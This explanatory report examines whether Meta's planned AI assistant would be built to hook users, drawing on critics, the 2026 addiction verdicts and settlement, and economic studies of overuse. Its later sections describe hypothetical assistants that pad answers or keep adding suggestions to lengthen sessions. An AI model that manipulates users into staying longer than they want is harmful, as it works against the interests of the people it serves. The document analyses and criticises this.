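Heer's larger complaint was that Zuckerberg keeps changing his mind about what his company stands for. In 2019 he promised a "privacy-focused" network with encrypted messages across all its products, self-deleting posts, and apps that worked with other companies' apps. By mid-2025 Messenger encrypted messages by default but Instagram did not, and the self-deleting posts had not appeared. Facebook later turned to the metaverse, an immersive virtual world, and renamed itself Meta after it. Jeremy Daly, a software consultant who uses AI every day, writes in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that the division behind the metaverse has had operating losses of more than $80 billion. He thinks the episode shows how Zuckerberg presents a possible future as an inevitable one to keep shareholders patient.

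Both writers qualified their arguments. Heer credited Meta with the encryption it did deliver, and Daly said the metaverse's failure does not prove that AI will fail.

Open-source AI is perhaps the better comparison. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer than the alternatives. A year later, as Heer noted, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, and the first model from Wang's lab was closed. By August 2026 he was promising to "resume releasing some open source models soon". Zuckerberg may have had good reasons each time, but he had presented openness as a matter of principle, and his position changed with Meta's circumstances. A commitment not to hook people would come under similar pressure if it began to cost the company money.

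Newton went back further, to Facebook, which Zuckerberg had also sold as a way to empower ordinary people. Minda Smiley, an analyst at eMarketer, made a related point to the Associated Press, quoted in Osmonbekov (2026), *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*. She said the optimism of Zuckerberg's essays stands in "stark contrast" to growing anger over claims that social media has harmed and addicted children, and that this could make it harder for Meta to build credibility in AI. Her comment does not address whether people should believe Meta.

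Wang partly conceded this objection in advance when he told people not to rely on Meta's word, which makes its broken promises less relevant to his case. But Meta's record also includes how it treated people who were free to leave Facebook and Instagram, and that is evidence about the incentives he asked people to trust.

### Vagueness

Many critics complained that Mark Zuckerberg's account of superintelligence was vague. Futurism called his 2025 letter "hazy", and Engadget complained in *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'* that he did not explain how the technology would help humanity. His 2026 essay was ten times as long and got much the same reception. PC Gamer titled its article *Mark Zuckerberg's rambling AI manifesto is 6,434 words of high-handed platitudes*, and a Bloomberg column found the strategy "more buzzword than progress".

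Daly supported the complaint by pointing out that the essay uses "superintelligence" more than fifty times without defining it, giving a way to measure it or describing what would prove that Meta had built it. Meta can therefore count any feature it releases as progress and defer whatever its models can't do to a future version.

Wang seems to have expected this kind of response. According to the Digital Watch transcript, he joked earlier in his speech about people from big tech making "grand but vague assertions", and said Meta did not have to be vague because people were already using its AI.

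Nothing in Wang's description of personal superintelligence requires more than human intelligence. Daly noticed the same about the essay's stories, in which Zuckerberg's agent monitors his sleep and suggests recipes for him to bake with his daughter. For Daly, the fact that these are ordinary product features counts against the grand claims. For Wang's claim it is almost an advantage, because people can check whether those who use Meta's assistant become more active without waiting for superintelligence. Heer joked in 2025 that the finished product might be animated stickers in chats, but since September 2026 there has been an actual agent to examine. The critics who complained of vagueness focused on "superintelligence" and did not address "active", the word Wang most needed to define.

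### Data collection

An assistant that plans someone's diet and keeps track of their friendships has to know a lot about that person. Karpf suspected that this was much of the appeal for Meta. Meta has behavioural data on billions of people, much more than OpenAI or Anthropic has, so it would gain an advantage if AI became more personal.

Zuckerberg's 2026 essay made the worry more concrete by describing an agent that watches him train and sleep. Osmonbekov discussed this alongside the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy improperly obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Daly recalled the $5 billion penalty Meta agreed to in 2019 for violating an earlier privacy order. He also complained that Zuckerberg promised a private mode without giving a technical design or delivery date. Meta answered part of this criticism four weeks later with its privacy promises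 for Muse.

An assistant could protect users' privacy and still be very hard to stop using, so most of this criticism does not address Wang's statement about getting hooked. It is more relevant to his incentive argument, which assumes that people will refuse an assistant they don't trust. Heer had questioned that assumption six months earlier. He wrote that Meta had worn down people's expectations of privacy and its services were still everywhere, so maybe it did not need their trust for AI either. He offered this as speculation, but the popularity of Meta's apps after repeated privacy scandals gives it some support.

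### Dependence

The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* argued that an agent such as Meta's, embedded in someone's health, finances and relationships, is by design "a formidable data-harvesting and dependency engine". The article does not explain how the dependency would come about, and other critics have used the idea of dependency quite differently.

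Daly worried about people depending on one supplier. Under Zuckerberg's plan, billions of people would run agents from one company, on computers it owns and under rules it writes. Daly compared this to giving everyone a terminal connected to "the king's computer", which leaves the king in charge. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise argued that distributing AI through a private corporation does not necessarily decentralise power.

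People can depend on a supplier, such as an electricity company, without being hooked. But if switching is hard, they may stay with an assistant that no longer helps them, whereas Wang assumed they would leave. Daly also rejected the choice Zuckerberg offered between AI controlled by a few and AI handed out by Meta. Governments could, for example, require independent audits or make companies liable for harm, and either would give Wang's sceptics a firmer assurance than incentives.

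Sherry Turkle, the founding director of MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, was more troubled by what people would hand over to the AI. She told Osmonbekov that Zuckerberg's vision would "delegate things that other people savor", and she asked what the agent was doing in his kitchen that a loving father couldn't or wouldn't want to do. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* similarly objected that Zuckerberg never considers that some people may not want an agent working on their hobbies.

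Turkle's criticism is the most direct challenge to Wang's claim about the AI's purpose, although she was talking about Zuckerberg. She fears that the AI would take over some of what people do for themselves and come between them and those they love, even if they spent less time looking at screens.

Her example is debatable. In Zuckerberg's account, the agent plans the recipe, orders the ingredients and offers suggestions, but he and his daughter still do the baking. A parent who gets home at seven might not bake at all without that help. The Bloomberg columnist would reply that choosing a recipe and buying the ingredients together is part of the fun, which is surely true for some families.

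Wang's examples differ in the same way. Few people value the time they spend phoning venues. Helping someone "show up as a better friend" is more delicate. A reminder to call a friend who has had an operation probably helps the friendship, but a message that the AI writes and sends by itself may not. Whether Wang is right about relationships depends on which of these features Meta builds and which ones people choose to use.

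### Favourable readings

Some of the suspicious readers still saw merit in the idea. The Next Web wrote that the essay could also be a sincere attempt to spread a technology that might otherwise end up in a few hands, and that this reading and the hostile one could both be true. Newton agreed with Zuckerberg that AI will give people "incredible new creative tools" and help them organise their lives, though Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta's. Despite his complaints, Heer more or less believed that Meta had the money and reach to bring such a product to billions of people.

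The case for wide access is strongest for people who have no other help. In New Delhi, Wang described iSTEM, an Indian project whose voice-first AI tools give people with disabilities career guidance and textbooks in formats they can use. He said more than 20 million Indians with disabilities are locked out of education, jobs and digital services. A student who can't read a printed textbook may gain a great deal from spending more time with such a tool, and fear of screens alone would be a poor reason to deny it. Daly questioned how much help the free version would give. Under Zuckerberg's auction, the people who can pay most would get the most capable assistance.

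Zuckerberg also claims that Meta differs from its rivals because it wants to help individuals while they automate people's work. The products partly support this. Osmonbekov contrasts Meta's emphasis on home life with the agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which lean towards office work. The effect on jobs is less certain. Heer pointed out that Meta's image generators already do the work of artists and photographers. Daly pointed out that a model that helps a worker create something can also help an employer do without that worker.

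Whatever it means for jobs, Meta's emphasis on home use does not make its AI less likely to hook people, and may make it more likely. An employer who pays for an office agent wants the work finished and has reason to complain if the agent wastes staff time. At home there is no employer to complain, and Meta's feeds also compete for people's free time.

Business analysts were kinder to the strategy, though not always for reasons that would reassure Wang's audience. *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025) quotes two of them. Mike Proulx of Forrester thought superintelligence gave Meta a "North Star" to rally around, and observed that Zuckerberg had named glasses, not the apps, as the main way it would enter people's lives. This mildly supports Wang's claim, because a company that sells glasses can make money without selling users' attention.

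Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, liked Meta's prospects because it was using AI to increase its number of daily users, and revenue was rising too. He was speaking six months before New Delhi and about the whole company, but much the same thing worries the sceptics. Neely's business case for Muse, which is based on what people buy, fits Wang's account better.

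## What have courts and settlements established about Meta's existing apps?

When Wang described this worry in New Delhi, a jury was already hearing a case about it. On 18 February 2026, the day before his speech, Mark Zuckerberg went to court in Los Angeles, where a young woman was suing Meta over what she called a childhood addiction to social media. Five weeks later the jury found against Meta. A New Mexico jury had also found against the company a day earlier, on rather different grounds. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion to settle with most US states.

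All three cases concern Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other existing apps, not the assistant Wang was promising. But he asked sceptics to judge Meta by its incentives, and Meta has been acting on those incentives in these apps for years.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff was 20, and the court used only her initials, KGM, and her first name, Kaley. She said her addiction had worsened her mental health struggles, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). She sued Meta, Google (which owns YouTube), TikTok and Snap, but TikTok and Snap settled before the trial for undisclosed sums.

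Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts as the user moves down, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. Both remove a moment when someone might have decided to stop, and autoplay in particular fits Wang's description of people "passively staring at screens".

KGM's lawyers argued about design rather than content because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields internet companies from liability for most of what other people post. If KGM had blamed particular videos, Meta could have answered that someone else made them, but Meta built the endless feed itself. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) quotes Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, as saying that courts had become more sceptical of the industry's broad claims to immunity.

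Design and content are hard to separate. People would not keep scrolling through an endless feed that bored them, so the pull of infinite scroll must depend partly on what the feed contains. Lawyers for Meta and Google objected many times during the five-week trial that questions were straying into content.

On 25 March the jury found that negligence by both Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing KGM harm. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish bad conduct. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so a company can negligently hook people without wanting to. Wang was answering a worry about what Meta "really wants", which is a stronger accusation. The punitive damages suggest that the jury thought Meta's conduct was worse than ordinary carelessness, and ABC News says the jury determined that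 Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

At the rate of its third quarter of 2026, Meta earns $6 million from advertising in about 13 minutes. The verdict matters more because thousands of similar cases are pending. Bansal counted 3,137 in the federal proceedings alone, with thousands more in California's state courts. Awards of $6 million in every federal case would total about $19 billion, shared among several companies. Some cases will fail and others will settle, so this is not a forecast, but it shows why Meta would fight hard over a small award.

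Meta and Google asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in early June. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube said it would appeal too. A higher court could overturn the verdict on a legal point, such as Section 230, without deciding that the apps are harmless.

### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico's case was mainly about dangers other than compulsive use. The state's attorney general accused Meta of enabling child sexual exploitation on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On 24 March a jury found that the company had violated state law and ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties (CGTN, 2026). ABC News reported that the verdict covered harm to children's mental health as well as their safety. Meta said it disagreed and would appeal.

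The court later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to reduce harm to young people, which brought the total to $942 million by Bansal's count. The judgment is serious evidence about how well Meta protects children from predatory adults, but much weaker evidence about whether its apps keep people hooked, because an app can be dangerous even to a child who opens it once a week.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the protections his state secured in court include a ban on romantic and sexualised AI chatbot interactions with minors.

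### The states' trial in Oakland

A federal lawsuit that 29 states filed in 2023 came closest to testing whether Meta's statements can be trusted. The states alleged that Meta had designed features to drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and had misled the public about the risks. They also accused it of breaking the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) by collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

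Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let much of the case go ahead after hearing arguments in April 2024. In her order, which FindLaw reproduces, she wrote that the alleged "yearslong public campaign of deception" fit readily within the states' consumer laws. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they would break the law.

In June 2026 the judge rejected Meta's attempt to dispose of the claims before trial, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). She found real disputes of fact about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about users under 13. She also ruled that, if COPPA applied to Meta, the company had not met the law's requirements on parental notice and consent. WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* explains that Meta's policy bars children under 13, but some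 get around it with false birth dates.

The trial opened on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. A jury of eight would advise the judge, who would make the final ruling. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began his testimony on 25 August. The states announced the settlement the next morning, before Zuckerberg had testified or the judge had ruled.

So nobody ruled on whether Meta had deceived the public. Meta denies the allegations, and the agreement says that it is not an admission of wrongdoing and sets no precedent in states that did not join, according to PPC Land. Lawyers in other cases mostly cannot use it as evidence.

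The size of the payment also doesn't show that Meta expected to lose. The company had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts considered unlikely, if not impossible (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). A company that took the figure seriously could reasonably pay $17 billion to avoid a 1.2% chance of owing that much. The states also had reason to accept, because a trial might have won them nothing and appeals could have taken years.

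### What Meta agreed to pay and change

Forty-seven states joined the settlement, along with the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and Puerto Rico. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) does not list Florida, New Mexico or Texas. Texas made its own agreement with Meta, and AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (November 2026) puts the combined value of the two agreements at about $18 billion.

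Reports of the total differ because part of it is conditional. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that, of the $18 billion figure, Meta expects to pay about $12.7 billion over ten years. It would pay the other $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar safety measures and make matching payments. Almost 30% of the $18 billion therefore depends on companies that were not parties to the lawsuit.

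The main limits on use apply by default to everyone under 18:

- Teenagers get two hours a day, and only a parent can lift the limit. It falls to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms.
- The apps close to them between midnight and 6 a.m., again unless a parent decides otherwise. With other platforms on board, the block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
- Meta must hold back notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during the school day.
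- Teenagers can choose a feed that is not personalised.

Meta must also stop showing users under 18 how many likes a post has, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and do more to detect users' ages. Most of the terms last ten years. An independent auditor will have access to raw data, internal documents and staff, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general, according to Tech Policy Press.

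These terms include numbers, deadlines and checks by someone outside Meta, all of which Wang left out of his speech. They also show that Meta can build a product that prompts people to stop using it, which it agreed to do for teenagers in the second week of a trial.

The terms don't go as far as the states had wanted. Bansal reported before the trial that the four states were expected to ask for an end to infinite scroll and the deletion of algorithms built on children's data, but California's summary of the settlement lists neither. A daily two-hour limit reduces the harm an endless feed can do, but only for teenagers who would otherwise exceed it.

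Gonzalez Rogers also raised doubts at a hearing on 26 August. She asked about ways round the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise their accounts, Daily Journal reported. She also questioned whether the conditional payments would ever have to be made. The lawyers replied that various states were suing the other companies or pursuing laws with similar requirements. She called the deal "an excellent way to resolve these issues" and entered the judgment the same day, which made its terms enforceable in court.

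The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, objects that the settlement does not change Meta's business model. It calculates that $1.7 billion a year is about ten days of Meta's profit. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Meta would lose the same amount if people spent about 0.7% less time in its apps and saw ads at the same rate and price. A payment of that size gives Meta little reason to want people to use its apps less. The time limits for teenagers could matter more, because they directly reduce the time Meta earns money from, though teenagers are only some of its users.

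Meta accepted a one-hour limit only if competitors did the same, presumably because a teenager shut out of Instagram after an hour can open TikTok. Wang had argued that competition would force Meta to behave responsibly, but here Meta seems to have seen it as a reason not to limit use too strictly on its own. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Tech Policy Press that Meta was trying to move the whole industry towards strict age checks and controls on children's use, and that "it might work".

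He was less hopeful about Meta's other aim of limiting further lawsuits. According to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the settlement does not release claims by individuals or school districts, and thousands of those continue. The federal court has picked eleven as test cases, five from individuals and six from school districts. The case from Breathitt County's schools in Kentucky was due to be tried first, in June, but it settled in May for $27 million, of which Meta paid $9 million.

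California's list of required changes doesn't mention AI chatbots. Torrez told Fortune he had hoped a national settlement would match New Mexico's protections, including its chatbot ban. Most states got detailed rules for the feeds while teenagers' use of Meta's assistants was becoming a separate problem. The settlement also forbids Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. This rule could apply to a false claim about the two-hour limit, but it would be much harder to use against a broad statement about what personal superintelligence is for.

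### Internal documents and testimony

The states' case drew on Meta's own research and messages. The states began investigating after newspapers, starting with The Wall Street Journal in 2021, reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm the mental health and body image of teenagers, especially girls.

On 25 August 2026 the states showed a 2023 slide about how to respond to government regulation, which read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Francesco Fogu, an Instagram design director who co-wrote the presentation, said he did not remember writing the line, according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). One slide does not establish company policy, and the sentence could be a blunt description of options. Still, the line describes a fine as a cost Meta can weigh against the cost of complying, and anyone who judges the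 company by its incentives would want to know how large a fine must be to make it comply.

The same day, lawyers questioned Mosseri about documents showing that Meta's lawyers had altered a report on teen safety. He denied a cover-up and said, "I'm not trying to encourage my team to hide anything", according to KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*. Outsiders who rely on what Meta publishes about its own products, as Wang invited them to do with model cards, would want to know what the first draft contained, though lawyers often edit sensitive reports for legitimate reasons. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps communications with lawyers confidential.

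Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, had testified the week before about how long people spend in the apps, which neither of those documents covers. He said the company consistently put profit ahead of safety, and focused on how often and for how long people used its products even when this was bad for them. He told the court that Meta earns nothing from people who "step away from the product".

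Meta indisputably depends on the time people spend on its apps, but whether it knowingly accepted harm to users in exchange is contested. Béjar worked at Meta and was in a position to see whether it did, but he has also publicly criticized the company for years, and nobody in Oakland reached a verdict on what he said.

### Meta's defence

Meta responded to the Los Angeles jury's verdict by saying that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and "cannot be linked to a single app". It repeated the statement when it appealed.

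The first half is surely right. Family, school, sleep, illness and friendships all affect a teenager's mental health, and several of them also affect how much time that teenager spends on a phone. Unhappiness may lead a child to use Instagram more, so the link between heavy use and unhappiness does not show that the app caused the unhappiness. This makes it hard to say how much of a national rise in teenage depression is due to Meta.

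The jury had to decide the narrower question of whether negligence by these companies was a substantial factor, though not necessarily the only one, in the harm to KGM. It found both Meta and YouTube negligent, so it did not blame a single app. Meta's statement is therefore a better response to sweeping claims about a generation than to the verdict.

Meta also says it is confident in its record of protecting young users, and points to its separate accounts for teenagers, which have stronger privacy, restrict messages and limit what they see. Ortutay reports that child safety experts and some former employees dismiss these features as largely cosmetic. The auditor's access to internal data should eventually give the states better evidence on this than either side's claims.

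### Children and adults

All three cases concern harm to minors. KGM was an adult when she sued, but her claim was about an addiction that began in childhood. COPPA covers only children under 13, and the limits in the settlement protect only people under 18. The worry Wang conceded, that Meta wants to get "you" hooked, applies to people of any age.

Some of the evidence also applies to adults. They get the same infinite scroll and autoplay, which remove opportunities to stop, and Meta earns money from their time in the same way. If the jury was right that Meta was careless about how these features affected a child, it is reasonable to question how carefully Meta considered their effects on other users.

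The finding of harm applies less well to adults. Children have less self-control and less experience of judging what is good for them, and the law expects companies to take more care with them. Many adults who watch Reels for an hour enjoy it and don't want to stop. Others want to stop and find that they can't, but the best evidence about them comes from experiments on self-control, not from these trials. The courts have not decided how many adults are in that position or whether Meta owes them anything. The settlement no longer requires Meta to apply the daily limit, the night-time block or the ban on like counts once a user turns 18.

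## Would competition stop Meta from building an addictive assistant?

Wang's incentive argument is that people will leave Meta for a competitor if its AI does not serve them. To rule out an assistant that hooks people, the argument needs four premises:

1. Users can tell whether the assistant serves them.
2. They can leave.
3. They do leave when it does not serve them.
4. Meta loses more from their leaving than it gains from overuse.

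All four are plausible for an assistant that books the wrong flight. Overuse is a harder case because people who overuse an assistant haven't abandoned it. Most economic research on overuse concerns social media, so it applies to assistants only where the two are alike.

### Can users tell whether an assistant serves them?

People often do things they planned not to do. One cause is **present bias**, the tendency to give rewards more weight when they are immediate than when planning ahead. Suppose a man values watching more videos at eleven at night at 8 points and being tired the next day at minus 10, and he counts anything in the future at 70% of its value. In the morning, both are in the future, so the videos count for 5.6 and the tiredness for minus 7, and he plans to go to bed at eleven. At eleven, the videos count for the full 8 and the tiredness still counts for minus 7, so he keeps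 watching.

A company that sees only what he did would conclude that he wanted more videos. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modeled this mistake mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the company to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because a guest keeps eating them, even though the guest would rather the host took the bowl away.

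The user in their model has two selves. An impulsive self reacts to each item as it appears, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise a more thoughtful self decides whether to stay. The outcome depends on what the items are like:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the thoughtful self, and *W* is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- *q*, the span, is the chance after each item that the thoughtful self still wants more.
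- *p*, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item draws the impulsive self on to another.

Two formulas follow for a user who opens the app:

> average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
>
> average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both, the first term covers the time the person wanted to spend, and the second covers the extra time they stay on without benefiting. The company can observe how long a session lasts but not how much the person benefits from it.

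Suppose a woman plans a holiday with an AI assistant and means to spend 30 minutes. She finishes the plan in that time, but each answer ends with another intriguing suggestion, and she stays for 50. Say a minute of useful planning is worth 2 points to her, a minute spent elsewhere is worth 1, and a minute of the extra conversation is worth nothing. Compared with spending the time elsewhere, she gains 30 points in the first 30 minutes and loses 20 in the next 20, which leaves her 10 points ahead.

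| Unwanted minutes | Session length the company records | Her net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 50 | 10 |
| 30 | 60 | 0 |
| More than 30 | 0, because she stops using it | 0 |

Her session is 67% longer and her benefit is two-thirds smaller than with an assistant that lets her go on time. A product team with a target for session length would count the extra 20 minutes as a success and look for ways to add more.

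The third row illustrates a general result. If a company can change only how moreish its product is, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. If the product becomes any more moreish, she quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". So Wang is right that Meta would eventually lose her. But she would tolerate losing nearly all the benefit she got from the assistant before leaving, and the company's figures would keep improving until then.

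The model doesn't include a competitor, but one is easy to add. Suppose a rival's assistant is slightly worse at planning, worth 1.8 points a minute, but doesn't keep her past 30 minutes. Its net benefit is 24 points. If she knows she will overrun with the first assistant, she compares 24 with 10 and switches, as Wang predicts. If she expects to stop on time, she compares 24 with 30 and stays. Competition protects her only if she can foresee her overuse, which is hard to do when choosing an app.

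Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company sincerely wants its users to be happy. The company makes the mistake of treating use as a sign of benefit, and Meta could make the same mistake even if Wang described its purpose honestly.

They show that maximising use comes close to maximising benefit when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is of roughly equal value. A tool for filling in tax forms probably meets that description. They also show that use can rise without more benefit, even with no pull on the impulsive self, when a product takes longer to give people what they came for. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. An assistant that spreads a simple answer over six messages has the same fault, though some users might just think it thorough.

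One objection to the model is that the self who makes plans is not always right. A person who means to read for half an hour and finishes the novel at two in the morning may be delighted. Behaviour alone cannot show whether people are glad they stayed longer than planned, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking them. A company could survey people about how long they had wanted to stay, or check whether they are more or less satisfied after longer sessions. Meta could do this for an assistant quite cheaply.

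### How much use comes from poor self-control?

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured the problem with an experiment on about 2,000 American adults in 2020. They recruited participants through Facebook ads and recorded their screen time with an Android app. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these people were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. This is evidence of habit formation, in which using something now makes a person want it more later.

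The experiment also tested self-control by letting some participants set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% did, and average use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. People with no self-control problem would have no reason to pay for a tool that blocks their own apps.

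The researchers then combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is about twice the reduction that the limits produced, and the estimate depends on the model's assumptions as well as the experiment. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the work, reports that such use varied widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%.

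The sample was not representative of American adults, though reweighting it to match that population raised the estimate. The researchers guided people through setting their limits and think the tool would have had less effect without that help. The experiment predates most short-form video and took place early in the pandemic, when people used screens more than usual.

Two of the findings bear directly on Wang's argument. First, participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps in future, so many of them resemble the woman who expects to stop on time. Second, they lost much less from overuse than they gained from the apps. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $80 a year. They cite estimates that a single platform benefits Americans by $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year, after subtracting what people pay.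 Even the low figure is nearly $200 a year for each of the 254 million American users they assume.

A person in that position has good reason to stay, because leaving would solve an $80 problem but cost them $200. People could knowingly use an assistant more than they want to for years and still be right not to delete it. To punish Meta for the overuse, they would need a rival that is about as good but not addictive.

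### Leaving when everyone else stays

Even people who wish a product did not exist may be unwilling to give it up alone. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first alone and then along with others. They drew an offer of real money at random and made it only to students whose earlier answers implied they would accept, so students did best by answering honestly.

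| Four weeks without the app, average for its users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they asked for to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they asked for if other students received the same request | $39 | $37 |
| Payment they offered for all participants on campus to quit | $24 | $6 |

The last row shows that the average user would have paid to be rid of the app if everyone else lost it too, but a company that looked only at the first row would conclude that it was making its users much better off. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) attributes this difference to the harm that an app does to people who are not on it, who miss jokes, plans and news. Among Instagram users who wanted the app gone, 76% gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

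The evidence is weaker for Meta's Instagram than for TikTok. Instagram users offered an average of only $6 for a collective break, and only 46% would have paid anything. The students' answers to a direct question also did not fully match what they would pay. Although 60% of TikTok users would have paid for a collective break, only 33% said they would prefer a world without the app. Among Instagram users, 57% said they would prefer a world without it, more than the 46% who would have paid.

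Students probably care more than most adults about what their classmates are doing. Some of the researchers also founded a company, Nomo, that promotes collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the result. *Is Social Media a Trap?*, an early response in the form of a podcast episode by Benzell and Fradkin, discusses the experiment but does not replicate it. A separate survey cited by Bursztyn and colleagues offers some support, as nearly half of young adults in it wished that several popular platforms had never existed.

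An assistant that plans diets is unlikely to create this kind of trap, because people use it mostly for themselves, as they do a map, and can give it up without losing touch with anybody. When the researchers asked about Maps, an app with no social side, for comparison, only 5% of students preferred a world without it.

But Zuckerberg has described how other people's assistants could put anyone without one at a disadvantage. In his August essay, published by Meta, he imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and wins cases unfairly. He argues that everyone should therefore have one. By the same reasoning, someone might adopt an agent just because their landlord, their car dealer and the other side in their divorce all have one. That person might be glad to have the agent and still prefer a world where nobody had one.

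### Leaving an assistant that knows you

The main obstacle to leaving an assistant is **lock-in**, meaning that a user's data, habits and contacts are tied to the product. A personal AI gets better as it gathers information about its user. After three years, that may include which medicines the user takes, which relatives are not speaking to each other, and how the user likes a difficult email to sound. Daly lists health, relationships, finances, messages, calendar and location among the information Zuckerberg's agent would need.

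Someone who could save ten minutes a week with a better assistant might first have to spend six hours teaching it and reconnecting accounts. They would recover that time in 36 weeks. But present bias, which also leads people to overuse an assistant, makes them less likely to switch, because the six hours come now and the savings come later.

When switching is hard, companies tend to compete for new customers and treat them well, then take advantage of those who can no longer leave easily. An agent with no ads and strong privacy promises in its first year fits Wang's account, but it would also fit a plan to make money later. Muse hasn't existed long enough for anyone to tell which explanation is right.

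Data portability laws make switching easier, though less than their name suggests. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form and take it elsewhere. European regulators interpret this as including records of what a person did, but not the company's conclusions from those records. An export might therefore include a user's message about a sore knee but omit the assistant's inference that the user gives up on running plans in the third week.

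The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further and requires the largest platforms, including Meta, to offer continuous, real-time access to data, but only for services the European Commission has designated. The United States, where Meta launched Muse, has no general federal right to portability, although California gives its residents one. India's data protection act of 2023 doesn't include one either. Many of the people Wang addressed in New Delhi would therefore have no legal right to take their assistant's data to a competitor.

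Lock-in will probably be weaker for assistants than for Instagram, as long as companies let people export their conversations in full. A new assistant can read years of exported chats and recover much of the information the previous one had about the user, whereas someone who joins a new social network can't bring their friends along. People can also try a second assistant without giving up the first.

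### Have users left over advertising?

Wang assumed that rivals would win over the people Meta treated badly. Meta does have rivals. *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that Google's assistant had reached a billion monthly users. But the biggest rivals have been adopting advertising, the business model that makes people suspicious of Meta.

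OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, ten days before Wang's speech. The ads appear to adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, but not to people on more expensive plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company matches ads to the user's current conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads. Advertisers do not see the chats, and the company says ads do not affect answers. People on the free plan can opt out of ads if they accept fewer free messages a day.

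OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) also states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". This promise is more specific than anything in Wang's speech. Outsiders can't easily check it, and OpenAI now earns more when people on its free plan have more conversations that suit an ad. Still, the promise directly addresses the behaviour that worries Wang's critics, and a former employee or a leaked target could prove it false.

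Google has gone further with ads in search than in its assistant. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reported in October that the company was extending ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries, including India, and adding them to follow-up questions in the United States. According to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026), Google DeepMind has advertised for an engineering director to develop ads in the Gemini app. The listing describes using several messages from a chat to choose relevant ads. Such a system has more information to use when people keep talking.

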